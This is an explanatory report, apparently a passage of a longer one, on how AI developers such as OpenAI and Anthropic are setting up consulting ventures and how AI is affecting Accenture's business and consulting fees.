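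McKinsey's message to clients is more cautious. In a July 2026 newsletter, it called close to 60% of work hours "theoretically automatable" but acknowledged that few companies had seen a meaningful effect on profit. It blamed companies for adding AI to their existing processes without redesigning how they operate. McKinsey sells such redesigns, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the Danish surveys are consistent with it, since workers reported the largest savings where employers had invested in both tools and training.

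## Why have AI developers started consulting businesses?

If companies get little out of AI because they have not reorganised around it, they are unlikely to buy more, which is a commercial problem for AI developers. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a business that sends engineers into client companies to build AI systems. Both sell implementation more than strategic advice, so they compete mainly with Accenture and the Big Four.

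### The new ventures

Anthropic announced its venture on 4 May with the bank Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Private equity firms use investors' money to buy companies, try to make them more profitable and usually sell them a few years later. The backers committed about $1.5 billion, according to *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The intended clients are mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. For the largest companies, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) still points to consulting partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC.

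The venture bought Fractional AI, a small AI consultancy, in the same month. Fractional's founders now run the combined firm, which took the name Ode in July (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Fractional ended its eleven-month partnership with OpenAI when the deal closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*. Ode had roughly 100 engineers when it bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, in August.

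OpenAI launched its Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion from 19 investors, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it (OpenAI, 2026). On the same day OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a British consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, a firm started by former Palantir employees. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that this gave the Deployment Company hundreds of engineers. The Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients at the time, according to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* ("After Microsoft, OpenAI sets up a forward-deployed engineering company"), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft and Amazon have announced similar plans.

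In October the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was planning a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. The newspaper expected the consultancy to open offices in London and Berlin by the end of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, adds that the main targets are companies that sell software to other businesses. Hg's roughly 150 AI specialists, who already help the companies it owns, would continue to work alongside the new consultancy.

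### Why private equity is useful

Private equity firms bring AI developers customers as well as money. OpenAI's partners have stakes in more than 2,000 businesses. A sales team would normally have to win over each one separately, but an owner can recommend the service to all of them and often appoints their boards.

The owners can also gain from the service even if the consultancy itself earns them nothing. Suppose a fund owns a packaging company with an annual profit of €20 million, and similar companies sell for ten times their annual profit. If an AI system saves the company €2 million a year, its likely sale price rises from €200 million to €220 million. Buyers may also pay more for a company that uses AI well. Lichtenberg cites a finding that 85% of buyers consider AI in a company's finance department when they value the company.

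Investors put $4 billion into OpenAI's consulting arm, valuing it at $14 billion including the new money, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion*. Their terms are unusual, with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on profits. *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes the return as annual, which would come to $700 million a year. A company with 500 engineers would have to make $1.4 million in profit from each of them every year to cover it. Consulting fees are unlikely to bring in that much, so the guarantee probably depends on the rest of OpenAI's business.

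The guaranteed return makes the investment closer to a loan than to an ordinary share in a consultancy. It may also prevent a dispute over fees. OpenAI earns money whenever clients use its models, so it could accept fees that only cover the engineers' wages. Ordinary shareholders in the Deployment Company would want higher fees, but investors with a guaranteed return have less reason to object to low ones.

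These arrangements make the ventures' early sales hard to interpret. If the investors own many of the first clients, strong sales will not show that independent companies want the service.

### What forward-deployed engineers do

A forward-deployed engineer is employed by a technology supplier but spends much of their time working within a client's organization, building systems on the supplier's product. Zhao reports that OpenAI usually assigns one to five engineers to a client for a few months to several years.

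Suppose the supermarket chain's accounts staff match supplier invoices by hand against orders and deliveries. The engineers start by watching the staff work and finding out which invoices take longest. They agree with managers on one or two processes to change. Next they decide which records the model needs, which invoices it may approve alone and which a person must see. They write the software that connects the model to the ordering, warehouse and payment systems, then test it on last year's invoices and compare the results with what the staff paid. Finally they introduce it for a few suppliers, fix what goes wrong and extend it to the rest. OpenAI describes a typical engagement in much the same order.

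The example OpenAI cites most is the Spanish bank BBVA, which wanted to automate the credit documents it wrote once a year. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's technology chief, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* that OpenAI instead suggested a system that would assess credit risk continuously. The bank could then see within days how an event such as a war affected its loans.

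BBVA's own team had worked on its credit-risk tool for months before an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which some agents check the output of others. Accuracy then rose from under 60% to 80%. The new design may not explain the whole gain, because Fournier says the system also improved sharply as OpenAI moved from GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.5. BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, so it is not a neutral source.

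### From Palantir to the AI developers

The role comes from Palantir, which began sending engineers to intelligence agencies and military clients in the mid-2000s. Each client kept its data in different old systems, so Palantir's software was nearly unusable without heavy customisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*. When engineers kept building the same thing for different clients, Palantir made it a standard part of the product.

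The job title "forward-deployed engineer" dates from 2011, according to *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026). Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers, whose work usually had low status in technology companies, and nicknamed them "Deltas" after the US Army's Delta Force. Palantir's quarterly revenue has since reached $1.94 billion, up 93% in a year, Fortune (2026) reports, and other companies have copied the role. Job advertisements for it rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later, according to figures from the recruitment site Indeed cited in Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026).

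Some of that growth is relabelling. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* says that many firms serving Palantir's customers, including Fourth Age itself, call their consultants forward-deployed engineers by default. The work resembles an implementation consultant's, and the jobs differ more in how the employer earns its money.

| | Strategy consultant | Implementation consultant | Forward-deployed engineer |
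|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deliverable | Recommendations | A working system | A working system |
| Technology | Any, or none | Often several suppliers' products | Mainly the employer's product |
| Employer earns from | Fees | Fees | Fees and use of the product |

### What the developers gain

#### Customers who need help

AI developers say they started consulting because companies cannot put the models to work without help. Anthropic (2026) quotes Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, who calls the shortage of skilled implementers one of the biggest bottlenecks to adoption. Contrary Research's *The Rise of AI Services* (2025) reports that companies abandoned 42% of their AI initiatives in 2024, up from 17% the year before. Activant Capital quotes an MIT finding that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. Executives in the four-country survey reported better results than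 that, but both sources suggest that most companies had gained little.

Activant Capital accepts that there is a shortage of implementers but doubts that it explains the ventures. The developers could have addressed the shortage more cheaply by hiring more engineers and working through existing consultancies, and it does not explain why OpenAI would promise investors 17.5%.

#### Selling more of the model

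Activant Capital thinks AI developers have started consulting mainly because services increase use of their models. In its hypothetical example, an engineer costs $400,000 a year and builds systems that lead the client to spend $5 million on a model. At a margin of 50% to 70%, the developer earns $2.5 million to $3.5 million from that spending. At a 50% margin, $800,000 of model use would cover the engineer's cost even if the client paid no consulting fee. An independent consultancy has to recover the $400,000 from fees, so a developer could undercut it.

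The $5 million is an assumption, and the ventures are still too small for this to matter much. If each of Ode's 100 engineers brought in $1 million in fees, the total would be $100 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (its monthly revenue times twelve), which was $30 billion in April, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch AI Deployment Arms to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Chandler, 2026). Even $5 million of model use per engineer would add only 1.7%. The ventures make more sense as a bet on a much larger business later, which is how their backers describe them. A TPG partner expects the market for AI services to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

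#### Keeping customers

Developers also want customers who stay. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so a client that only sends questions to a model can easily change supplier. Switching is harder once a developer's engineers have built its model into the client's daily processes.

Suppose the supermarket chain spends €1 million a year on a model, and a rival supplier offers an equally good one for €600,000. If switching means changing a setting and doing some testing for €50,000, the savings cover the cost in six or seven weeks. If the chain has to rebuild and retest dozens of systems for €1.5 million, the savings take almost four years to cover the cost, so the original supplier could keep the customer without matching the rival's price.

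AI itself may weaken this lock-in, because agents are good at rewriting existing programs, which is part of moving a system to another model. The chain would still have to repeat its testing and retrain its staff.

#### Learning from clients

The engineers also find out where the models fail. Fournier gave the example of a model that reads documents badly, which OpenAI's researchers can fix by obtaining better training data once engineers report the problem. He said OpenAI trains on a customer's data only if the customer explicitly asks, which is rare. Work with clients has also led to new software, including OpenAI's kit for building agents. This feedback costs little extra once the engineers are on site, but OpenAI had a forward-deployed team before it created the Deployment Company, so feedback alone does not explain the new company.

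These motives can all apply at once. The terms of OpenAI's deal best fit the motives of selling models and retaining customers, because a company that guarantees investors a return on a consultancy presumably expects to earn more from it than consulting fees. Anthropic's motives are harder to infer, since nobody has reported a similar guarantee for Ode.

### Should clients do the work themselves?

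Critics such as Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer who teaches courses on testing AI systems, think that clients should learn to do this work themselves. Clients already have much of the knowledge it requires. In the invoice project, the accounts staff know that one supplier always bills in two parts and that another's delivery notes are unreliable. If outside engineers write the tests and then leave, the supermarket's staff may not notice when a new model starts handling those cases badly. Mazzucato and Collington make a similar argument about consultants in general.

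In the letter *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, Andrew Ng expects far more jobs for ordinary AI engineers than for forward-deployed ones. That fits a future in which most companies employ their own AI engineers.

A community bank may struggle to hire its own specialists, because it might need three for six months and none after that, and few would take such a job. Outsiders can also teach, as the consultants in Mumbai did. A client could get the benefits of both by pairing its own staff with the supplier's engineers and requiring the supplier to hand over the code and the tests.

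The work could also shrink as products improve. Contrary Research points out that demand for AI services depends on AI staying hard to deploy. Palantir turned repeated custom work into standard features, and AI developers are likely to do the same. Tools that connect models to common office software already replace some of the code engineers once had to write. Agents may take over more of the coding, though they still often fail on companies' private code.

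Anthropic argues the opposite. It says its models change monthly or even weekly, so clients' systems need constant updating. This is plausible while the models improve quickly, but a well-designed system should also get easier to update. If there is less coding to do and updating becomes routine, most of the remaining work will be choosing which processes to change and getting people to agree. Established consultancies have much more experience with that than AI developers.

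### Why consultancies invested in a competitor

McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company are among the Deployment Company's 19 backers, as is Bain Capital, an investment firm separate from Bain & Company. On Axios's generous reading, the consultancies will learn what OpenAI's models can do and what is coming next, and pass this on to clients. On its cynical reading, OpenAI has persuaded them to pay for a business that will cut them out.

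The stake would do little to make up for lost work. If a consultancy had invested $50 million at 17.5% a year, it would earn $8.75 million a year, which is very little for a firm with billions in revenue. Because profits are capped, the investment also cannot grow to match a large loss of business. Access to OpenAI's technology and clients better explains why consultancies invested. Fournier says that consultancies find it hard to keep up with the technology, and that working with OpenAI's engineers keeps them current.

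OpenAI needs the consultancies as well. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Wall Street Journal that AI developers have the technical skill but lack direct access to boards and top executives. OpenAI replied that it regularly discusses AI strategy with boards, but it has put $150 million into a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, that will help sell and install its products. Boston Consulting Group's head of alliances said consultants contribute most on wider organisational problems such as change management.

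It is not clear how OpenAI and the consultancies will divide the work. When The Decoder asked Fournier about this, he described the partnership but did not specify who would do what. OpenAI's engineers may build systems while consultants reorganise departments around them. But the Deployment Company also promises to redesign processes, so some overlap seems unavoidable.

### Advisers tied to no single model

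Clients of OpenAI's company can expect it to recommend OpenAI's models. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro*, puts the chance that it would choose an Anthropic model, even a better one, at "nil". Ode is slightly more open, calling itself "Claude-first" but using rivals' models where Claude does not fit, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*.

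Neutral advice is valuable because the best model keeps changing. OpenAI had the top score on the consulting tasks in APEX-Agents in January 2026, Anthropic had it in September and Google had it in November. A supermarket that committed to OpenAI in January would not have had the top-scoring model in September or November. It might not have lost much, since the invoice task probably needs a cheap, reliable model more than the best one, but a neutral adviser could also explain that.

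Activant Capital expects large buyers to start insisting on systems that can run on any model. It invests in technology companies, some of which may sell such systems, so it may have a financial interest in this forecast. Keeping a system able to run on any model costs money, and engineers who work closely with one developer may get more out of its newest features. OpenAI presents early knowledge of its future models as an advantage of the Deployment Company.

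A consultancy that serves several developers may not be neutral. McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini now have a financial interest in OpenAI's company, and many consultancies have partnerships with several suppliers that may reward them for sales. Clients can protect themselves by asking about these ties and keeping their own test cases. If the supermarket keeps 500 old invoices with the correct answers, it can test any new model on them and compare accuracy and cost without relying on an adviser's opinion.

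### AI-first consultancies

Smaller firms have built their services around AI from the start. Activant Capital lists Ciridae, Pit, Foaster and Tribe AI among them, along with Tomoro before OpenAI bought it. These firms must profit from services because they sell nothing else. The developers' ventures compete with them for engineers, and The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the ventures are still working out how to hire enough.

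One way out is to sell, as Tomoro, Fractional AI, Northslope and Casper Studios agreed to do between May and August 2026. Others try to become product companies. Distyl AI sends engineers to clients but builds on its own platform, which can run different models. Sierra and Decagon take over a whole process, such as customer service, and charge for the outcome.

There is little independent evidence of results. Ode and Casper both did work for the software company Sphera, where Ode says a custom tool cut bottlenecks from slow operational tasks by 70%. The Next Web notes that this covers one tool at one client and that Ode gave no starting figure. Without one, the 70% doesn't show how much time the tool saved. Fournier had no general formula for the return on AI projects, and said that much of what clients were putting into use had been started only six to twelve months earlier.

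#### Buying firms to automate them

Some investors want to own the businesses that AI changes. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, bought a health system in 2024 and launched a buyout fund later that year. In October 2025 it launched Percepta, whose researchers and engineers help clients with work such as detecting fraud, planning supply chains and processing permits. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, regards Percepta as effectively an AI consultancy.

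Suppose an accounting practice has annual fees of €10 million, wages of €6 million and a profit of €1.5 million. An investor buys it for eight times its profit, or €12 million. If AI lets the practice do the same work with a fifth fewer staff, it saves €1.2 million a year in wages, and profit rises to €2.7 million. At the same multiple, the practice is now worth €21.6 million. The investor has gained €9.6 million before the cost of the AI and any redundancy payments.

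The whole gain depends on the practice maintaining its fees. If competing practices make the same savings and clients negotiate their bills down by 12%, the practice loses €1.2 million in revenue and its profit falls back to €1.5 million. The clients then get the benefit of the automation that the investor paid for.

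## Are established firms losing work to AI?

An accounting practice that cuts its costs with AI gains little if its clients then negotiate the fees down. Large consultancies face the same pressure, and some clients may stop needing them for certain tasks. Accenture offers the best evidence on how far this has gone. It is publicly listed, so it publishes quarterly results, and it reports consulting separately from managed services. McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Bain and the Big Four are privately owned and disclose much less.

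### Accenture's results

Accenture reported revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026, up 5% in local currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates. Growth had been 7% the year before, when revenue was $69.7 billion. In Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), managers expected acquisitions to add about 1.5 percentage points to fiscal 2026 growth, so the existing business probably grew by about 3.5%.

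The table compares the two halves of the business. Its figures come from that call, held in June, and from AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Bookings are the value of new contracts, which becomes revenue as staff do the work.

| | Consulting | Managed services |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to August 2026 | $36.9 billion | $37.3 billion |
| Growth over the year, local currency | 3% | 6% |
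| Growth, March to May | 1% | 5% |
| Growth, June to August | 7% | 7% |
| Bookings per dollar of revenue, June to August | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Consulting grew more slowly, which would fit with AI replacing advice and analysis, but it recovered sharply in the summer even as AI models continued to improve. Consulting bookings had also grown for four quarters in a row by June. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that clients increasingly buy consulting as part of large managed services programmes because they want help changing their processes. Work sold this way may take longer to turn into revenue than a short project.

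Revenue from communications, media and technology companies rose by 10%, while revenue from health and public service clients rose by only 2%. Technology companies were among the earliest and heaviest users of AI, so if AI mainly replaced consultants, they should have been among the first to cut back. This is weak evidence against replacement, because many of these companies also had more money to spend than a health service or a government department.

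The consulting industry is probably growing more slowly than Accenture's results suggest. Accenture says it has taken significant market share from its closest listed rivals over the past four quarters. If so, those rivals grew more slowly as a group, and some of Accenture's growth came from work they lost.

### What counts as AI revenue

Until December 2025, Accenture reported its sales of "advanced AI" separately. According to Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won’t break it out*, the category covered generative AI, agents and physical AI, such as AI in robots, but not data work, older kinds of AI or software that automates fixed sequences of clicks.

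On this definition, AI revenue tripled to $2.7 billion in the 2025 financial year and AI bookings nearly doubled to $5.9 billion, according to AllMind's *Accenture plc (ACN) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. AI revenue rose by about $1.8 billion, while total revenue rose by about $4.8 billion. Without that increase in AI revenue, total revenue would still have grown by about 4.6%, so the rest of the business showed no sign of shrinking that year. The $1.8 billion was not all additional, however, because some clients presumably bought an AI project in place of an older kind of project.

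Accenture's AI revenue was about $1.1 billion in September to November 2025, the last quarter for which it gave figures, according to Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Stock Heads Toward 1-Month Low*. That was about 6% of the quarter's revenue. By then the company had booked about $11.5 billion of AI work across 11,000 projects but had earned only $4.8 billion from it, according to VectorShift. The average project was worth about $1 million, roughly the same as in the earliest count, when about 100 projects had brought in $100 million. Sweet said in June that the average size was rising steadily but still small.

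The definition could understate AI's importance. Sweet said that at least one in two advanced AI projects leads to a data project, which did not count as AI revenue. If a client spent $1 million on an agent and $3 million on cleaning up the records it needed, only the $1 million counted. A firm could also overstate its AI revenue if it added an AI assistant to a $50 million accounting system and counted the whole $50 million instead of just the assistant.

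Accenture stopped publishing the figures on the grounds that AI was becoming part of nearly everything it did. In October, Sweet said that "AI is now embedded across all of our work" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). Taken literally, that would count all $74.2 billion as AI revenue. A figure for "AI revenue" therefore means little without a definition, and two firms' figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

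Accenture now reports growth in its business with eight AI and data suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. Bookings from this group more than tripled in the 2026 financial year, and revenue more than doubled. The group includes Databricks and Snowflake, whose main products store and process data, so the new measure covers some work that the old one left out. Without a starting amount for bookings, readers can't tell whether the increase was large enough to matter to a company of Accenture's size.

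### How sales can rise while the shares fall

Accenture's shares fell by 32% between the start of 2025 and late September, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by 13%, according to AP's *Accenture* (2025). In December the shares traded at about $268. Between June and August 2026, the company bought back 17.6 million shares at an average of $131.89, about half the December price. Yet revenue and profit grew over the year, and adjusted earnings per share rose by 8% to $13.97.

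A share price depends on profits in every future year. If profits per share grow at a constant rate forever and the company pays them all out, the price should be:

price = next year's earnings per share / (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors want to earn each year for holding the shares. Assuming a required return of 9%, the formula gives the growth rate that would justify each price. The table uses the latest full-year earnings instead of next year's, which makes little difference.

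| Date | Share price | Price divided by earnings | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | $267.65 | 20.7 | 4.2% a year |
| June to August 2026, average buyback price | $131.89 | 9.4 | −1.6% a year |
| 1 October 2026 | $212.30 | 15.2 | 2.4% a year |

On these assumptions, the summer share price made sense only if profits were going to shrink every year. Investors may instead have become less certain and wanted a higher return for the risk. With a required return of 11%, the same price implies growth of 0.4% a year. The fall in the share price therefore shows that investors became more pessimistic or more nervous about Accenture, but it doesn't show which.

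Investors changed their minds quickly. After Accenture's June results, Jain and Khandelwal wrote in *Accenture postQ* (2026) that attention had shifted to weak bookings, particularly in managed services. A Citi analyst calculated that managed services bookings were more than $2 billion below the bank's forecast. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said that a couple of large deals had slipped into the next financial year for reasons specific to those clients. In the following quarter, managed services bookings reached a record $12.8 billion. The shares rose 15.8% in a day, to $212.30, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*.

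Long contracts are one reason why current sales can look healthy while a decline is coming. Suppose an IT services company has €1 billion a year in five-year contracts, and a fifth of them come up for renewal each year. Clients know that AI has made the work cheaper, so they renew at 20% less:

lost revenue = €200 million × 20% = €40 million a year

If the company also wins €80 million of new AI work, its revenue grows by 4%. But renewals in each of the next four years will cut revenue by another €40 million. If new work falls to €20 million a year, revenue will start to shrink by about 2% a year. Investors who expect this will sell the shares while revenue is still rising.

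The same delay can raise profits for a while. More than 65% of Accenture's bookings are now fixed-price contracts, including those with fees that depend on results. When AI cuts the hours a contract like this needs, the company keeps the saving until the contract ends.

### What clients are doing

The Irish Times reported in August 2026 that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four. In its results, Accenture described its pricing as stable over the full financial year but lower in many areas of the business from June to August, which is consistent with that report. McKinsey's clients want to tie its fees to results such as lower costs or higher profits, according to Business Reporter's *AI Talk* (2026). Such fees would change how firms write their contracts and how much they earn.

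Clients can get a lower price without moving any work, because AI makes their threat to move it more credible. Suppose the supermarket chain pays a supplier €2 million a year to process its invoices. Doing the work with its own staff would have cost €2.4 million, so the chain had no reason to leave. With AI agents, it could do the work in-house for €1.5 million a year plus €600,000 to set up, or €1.7 million a year over a three-year contract. The supplier now has to cut its price by 15% to keep the client.

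If the supplier also uses AI to cut its own costs from €1.7 million to €1.3 million, its annual profit rises from €300,000 to €400,000 even though its revenue falls. The client and the supplier share the saving and the contract continues, so counting cancelled contracts would understate AI's effect.

Accenture's accounts suggest that clients, staff and suppliers get most of the benefit of its higher productivity. Revenue per person rose in the 2026 financial year, partly because of AI. But gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of doing the work, barely changed. It was 32.8% from March to May, down from 32.9% a year earlier, and 32.0% from June to August, up from 31.9%. If the company had kept the savings, this margin should have risen. Lower prices, higher pay or spending on AI tools could have used up the gains.

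Some companies are using AI to take work away from outside firms. Bayer wants to use far fewer consultants on its SAP overhaul, Commerzbank has AI prepare analyses that it used to buy, and Bristol Myers Squibb is ending contracts for cybersecurity monitoring. Others are responding to AI by buying more from outside firms. The telecoms company BT, which like Bristol Myers Squibb is automating a kind of monitoring, has hired Accenture to build agents that detect and fix faults in its business customers' networks.

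AI can even move work from a client's own staff to a consultancy. The US retailer Bath & Body Works is combining scattered operations into a managed service run by Accenture, in which agents replace manual work. Such a deal may eliminate tasks done by the client's employees while the consultancy gains a contract. Sweet thinks clients increasingly want to avoid building things themselves because the technology changes so fast.

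Clients may pay for AI with money they would otherwise spend on consultants. Sweet said in June that clients were spending their budgets differently but that, even with AI, the budgets had not been increasing. If a company has a fixed technology budget of €10 million and its bill for AI models rises from €500,000 to €1.5 million, it has €1 million less for everything else, including consultants. Sweet did not think this was yet materially reducing spending on services. Accenture has started a business that helps clients cut their model bills.

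### Other causes of the slowdown

AI is only one of several things that have hurt consultancies since the pandemic. Many firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when clients rushed to move their operations online, and had too many people when the rush ended. Accenture announced 19,000 job cuts in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, which is too soon for AI to have replaced many consultants.

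#### Government contracts

The US government then cut back on consulting contracts. Accenture estimated that its federal business reduced total growth by about one percentage point, to 3%, from March to May 2026. Without that business, growth in the Americas would have been about 3% instead of 1%. The company expected its federal business to grow again from June, when the year-on-year comparison would no longer include a period before the cuts. This change in the comparison probably explains about one point of the rise in total growth from 3% to 7% the following quarter.

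#### War in the Middle East

The conflict in the Middle East left Accenture's revenue from March to May about $100 million below what it had expected, with the whole shortfall in consulting. Half came from the region and half from clients elsewhere who became more cautious, such as carmakers worried about petrol prices. Without the shortfall, consulting would have grown about 2% that quarter instead of about 1%. The direct effect worsened over the summer, but spending by cautious clients elsewhere stabilised.

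#### Small projects and deals

Clients have also been putting off small, optional projects. Sweet said the industry had had this problem for "a few years", so it began before agents could do much of a consultant's work. In January 2026, the best agent completed fewer than a quarter of the consulting tasks in Mercor's test. But AI could have contributed earlier if clients expected it to lower prices. A company that expects a €500,000 market study to cost half as much next year has a good reason to wait, and from the outside this delay looks the same as one caused by caution about the economy.

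Demand for consultants also depends on mergers, which about a third of the consultants surveyed in the Belgian study named as a common reason clients hire them. When companies make fewer deals, they need less help judging targets and combining departments. A drop in deals affects strategy firms more than Accenture, which earns half its revenue from managed services.

### Substitution and new demand

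These results could mean that AI is replacing work clients used to buy, while long contracts and price cuts delay and hide the loss. They could also mean that companies need so much help adopting AI that the new work more than makes up for the lost work. Accenture takes the second view. It says its opportunities from AI are greater than the effect of AI making its own work more efficient, and so concedes that this efficiency reduces its revenue.

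Both can be true at once, because revenue is the price of the work multiplied by the amount clients buy. If AI cuts the price by a fraction *p*, the amount has to rise by this much to keep revenue the same:

p / (1 − p)

To keep its revenue constant, a firm needs 11% more work after a 10% price cut, 25% more after a 20% cut, and twice as much after a 50% cut. Accenture's revenue grew by 7% in local currency from June to August, despite lower pricing in many areas. In those areas, the amount of work must have grown faster than revenue. Clients may be buying more tasks and paying less for each.

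How much more clients buy when prices fall probably differs by type of work. A company needs only one payroll run a month, so cheaper payroll creates little additional work. The same is true of routine monitoring, standard reports and the maintenance of old software, and clients can easily measure and demand the savings. These services best fit the view that AI is replacing firms' work, although managed services contracts, which include much of this work, have so far grown faster than consulting.

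Preparing data, modernising old systems and redesigning processes around agents fit the second reading. Many clients had postponed this work because it was too expensive, and they cannot use agents widely without it. Accenture says that much of its growth still comes from getting clients ready for AI. This demand could last for years, but a client only needs to clean up its old records once. Falling costs could also bring in buyers who previously could not afford consultants.

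Accenture is pursuing such buyers with a new business for companies with revenue of $300 million to $3 billion, a market it estimates at $240 billion a year. Sweet hopes this will make up for the small projects that large companies are postponing. Anthropic's Ode targets many of the same mid-sized companies.

Cybersecurity is harder to classify. Accenture's security revenue grew from about $700 million in 2016 to $10 billion in 2025, mostly before language models could have contributed much. AI now makes attacks easier and creates more systems to defend, but it also automates the monitoring that security firms sell.

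Strategy advice also seems to be under pressure, since spending on it grew more slowly than US inflation in 2025. But strategy firms could be writing more reports and charging less for each one.

Accenture is preparing for a future in which it sells less of its staff's time. It has bought software businesses whose revenue does not depend on the number of staff. It bought a majority stake in one of them, Dragos, whose product protects the computers that run power grids and factories. Dragos and the two smaller companies Accenture bought with it had recurring revenue of $208 million a year when the deals were announced, about 0.3% of Accenture's total revenue.

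For the year to August 2027, Accenture forecasts growth of 3% to 6% in local currency, of which 2 to 2.5 points would come from acquisitions. That leaves 0.5% to 4% for the existing business, which at the lower end would shrink after inflation.

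## How can consulting be priced when hours no longer measure the work?

A firm that sells less of its staff's time needs something else to charge for. Hourly billing has lasted because clients can count hours and compare rates, but cannot see how hard consultants think and often cannot tell whether the advice worked. In *方法论没有死，价格死了* ("The method isn't dead, the price is"), 李 (2026) describes the hour as a stand-in for value. Nobody could price an insight directly, but an analysis that took two weeks was usually more thorough than one that took two days.

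AI cuts the hours a project takes, so a firm that bills by the hour earns less for the same work. Suppose a market study used to take 200 hours at €250 an hour, for a fee of €50,000. With AI agents it takes 40 hours, plus €2,000 of computing. If the firm bills its hours at the old rate, the fee falls to €10,000. To keep the old fee, it would have to charge €1,250 an hour or quote a fixed price, and the client would struggle to judge whether either was fair. HFS Research (2026), which surveyed 304 of the world's largest companies, points out that the old contracts gave buyers rates, staffing plans and hours to compare, while work done by AI has no equivalent.

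Clients could ask for a record of computing costs instead of hours, but an agent that follows several dead ends uses more computing than one that finds the answer at once. Forrester's *Pay For The Tractor, Not Just The Farmer* suggests paying for the job, as a landowner would pay to have a field ploughed by lunchtime. The price would cover the provider's AI tools as well as its people, and the provider would have a reason to improve them, but paying by the job doesn't settle how much the job is worth.

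### What the client can observe

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*. They use principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose effort you cannot see, and argue that the best way to charge depends mainly on two things.

Outcome observability is how precisely the client can measure the result and trace it to the consultant's work. It is high for a firm that recovers overpayments to suppliers, since every recovered euro appears in the client's bank account. It is low for advice on whether to enter a new market, because the results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice.

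Input cost observability is how precisely the client can see what the work cost the consulting firm. It is high when a fixed team works recorded hours at known rates, and low when the firm relies on software or methods it developed for earlier clients.

When consultants use AI inside their own firm, the client receives the same slides as before but can no longer guess how much work went into them, so input costs become harder to observe. When a consulting firm installs an AI agent in the client's systems, the agent records its decisions, errors and running time, which can make outcomes easier to observe.

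### Five ways to charge

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos place five pricing forms on a map with these two dimensions as its axes.

| Pricing form | Client's view of results | Client's view of costs | What the client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Poor | Good | Hours multiplied by a rate |
| Project-based | Good | Good | A fixed fee for a defined deliverable |
| Access-based | Poor | Poor | A flat retainer for availability |
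| Outcome-based | Good | Poor | A fee that rises with the measured result |
| Hybrid | Partial | Partial | A base fee plus payments tied to inputs, results or both |

A retainer gives the consultant no direct financial reason to work harder. It can still suit a client who can judge neither results nor costs, because tying pay to either would mostly reward and punish luck. For example, a chief executive who wants an experienced adviser on call is paying for availability.

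A fixed project fee works only if payment depends on the deliverable being acceptable. If the supermarket chain paid for its new ordering system whether or not the system passed its tests, the supplier would have little reason to do the job well. With a clear test, the fee gives the supplier a strong incentive and exposes it to little risk from bad luck.

Fixed fees also affect who gains from AI. Suppose a project costs one firm €400,000 to deliver and another, which has reusable software, €250,000. If the client cannot tell which firm is which, it has to offer at least €400,000 to be sure that either would accept. The efficient firm then makes a profit of at least €150,000, which economists call an information rent. Competition reduces this rent, since a second efficient firm could offer to do the work for €300,000.

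Some clients will accept higher profits for their advisers if they get a share of the savings. Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed its advisers to move from hourly billing to fixed prices or performance fees, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. Greg Meyers, the drugmaker's technology chief, was happy for this to raise the advisers' margins as long as the company also benefited. The company also asked firms to change the teams that served it, because partners used to selling it more work each year were less open to new kinds of contract than newcomers were.

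### Splitting the fee between inputs and results

In the simplest version of the model, the client pays:

pay = base fee + *a* × measured result + *b* × reported inputs

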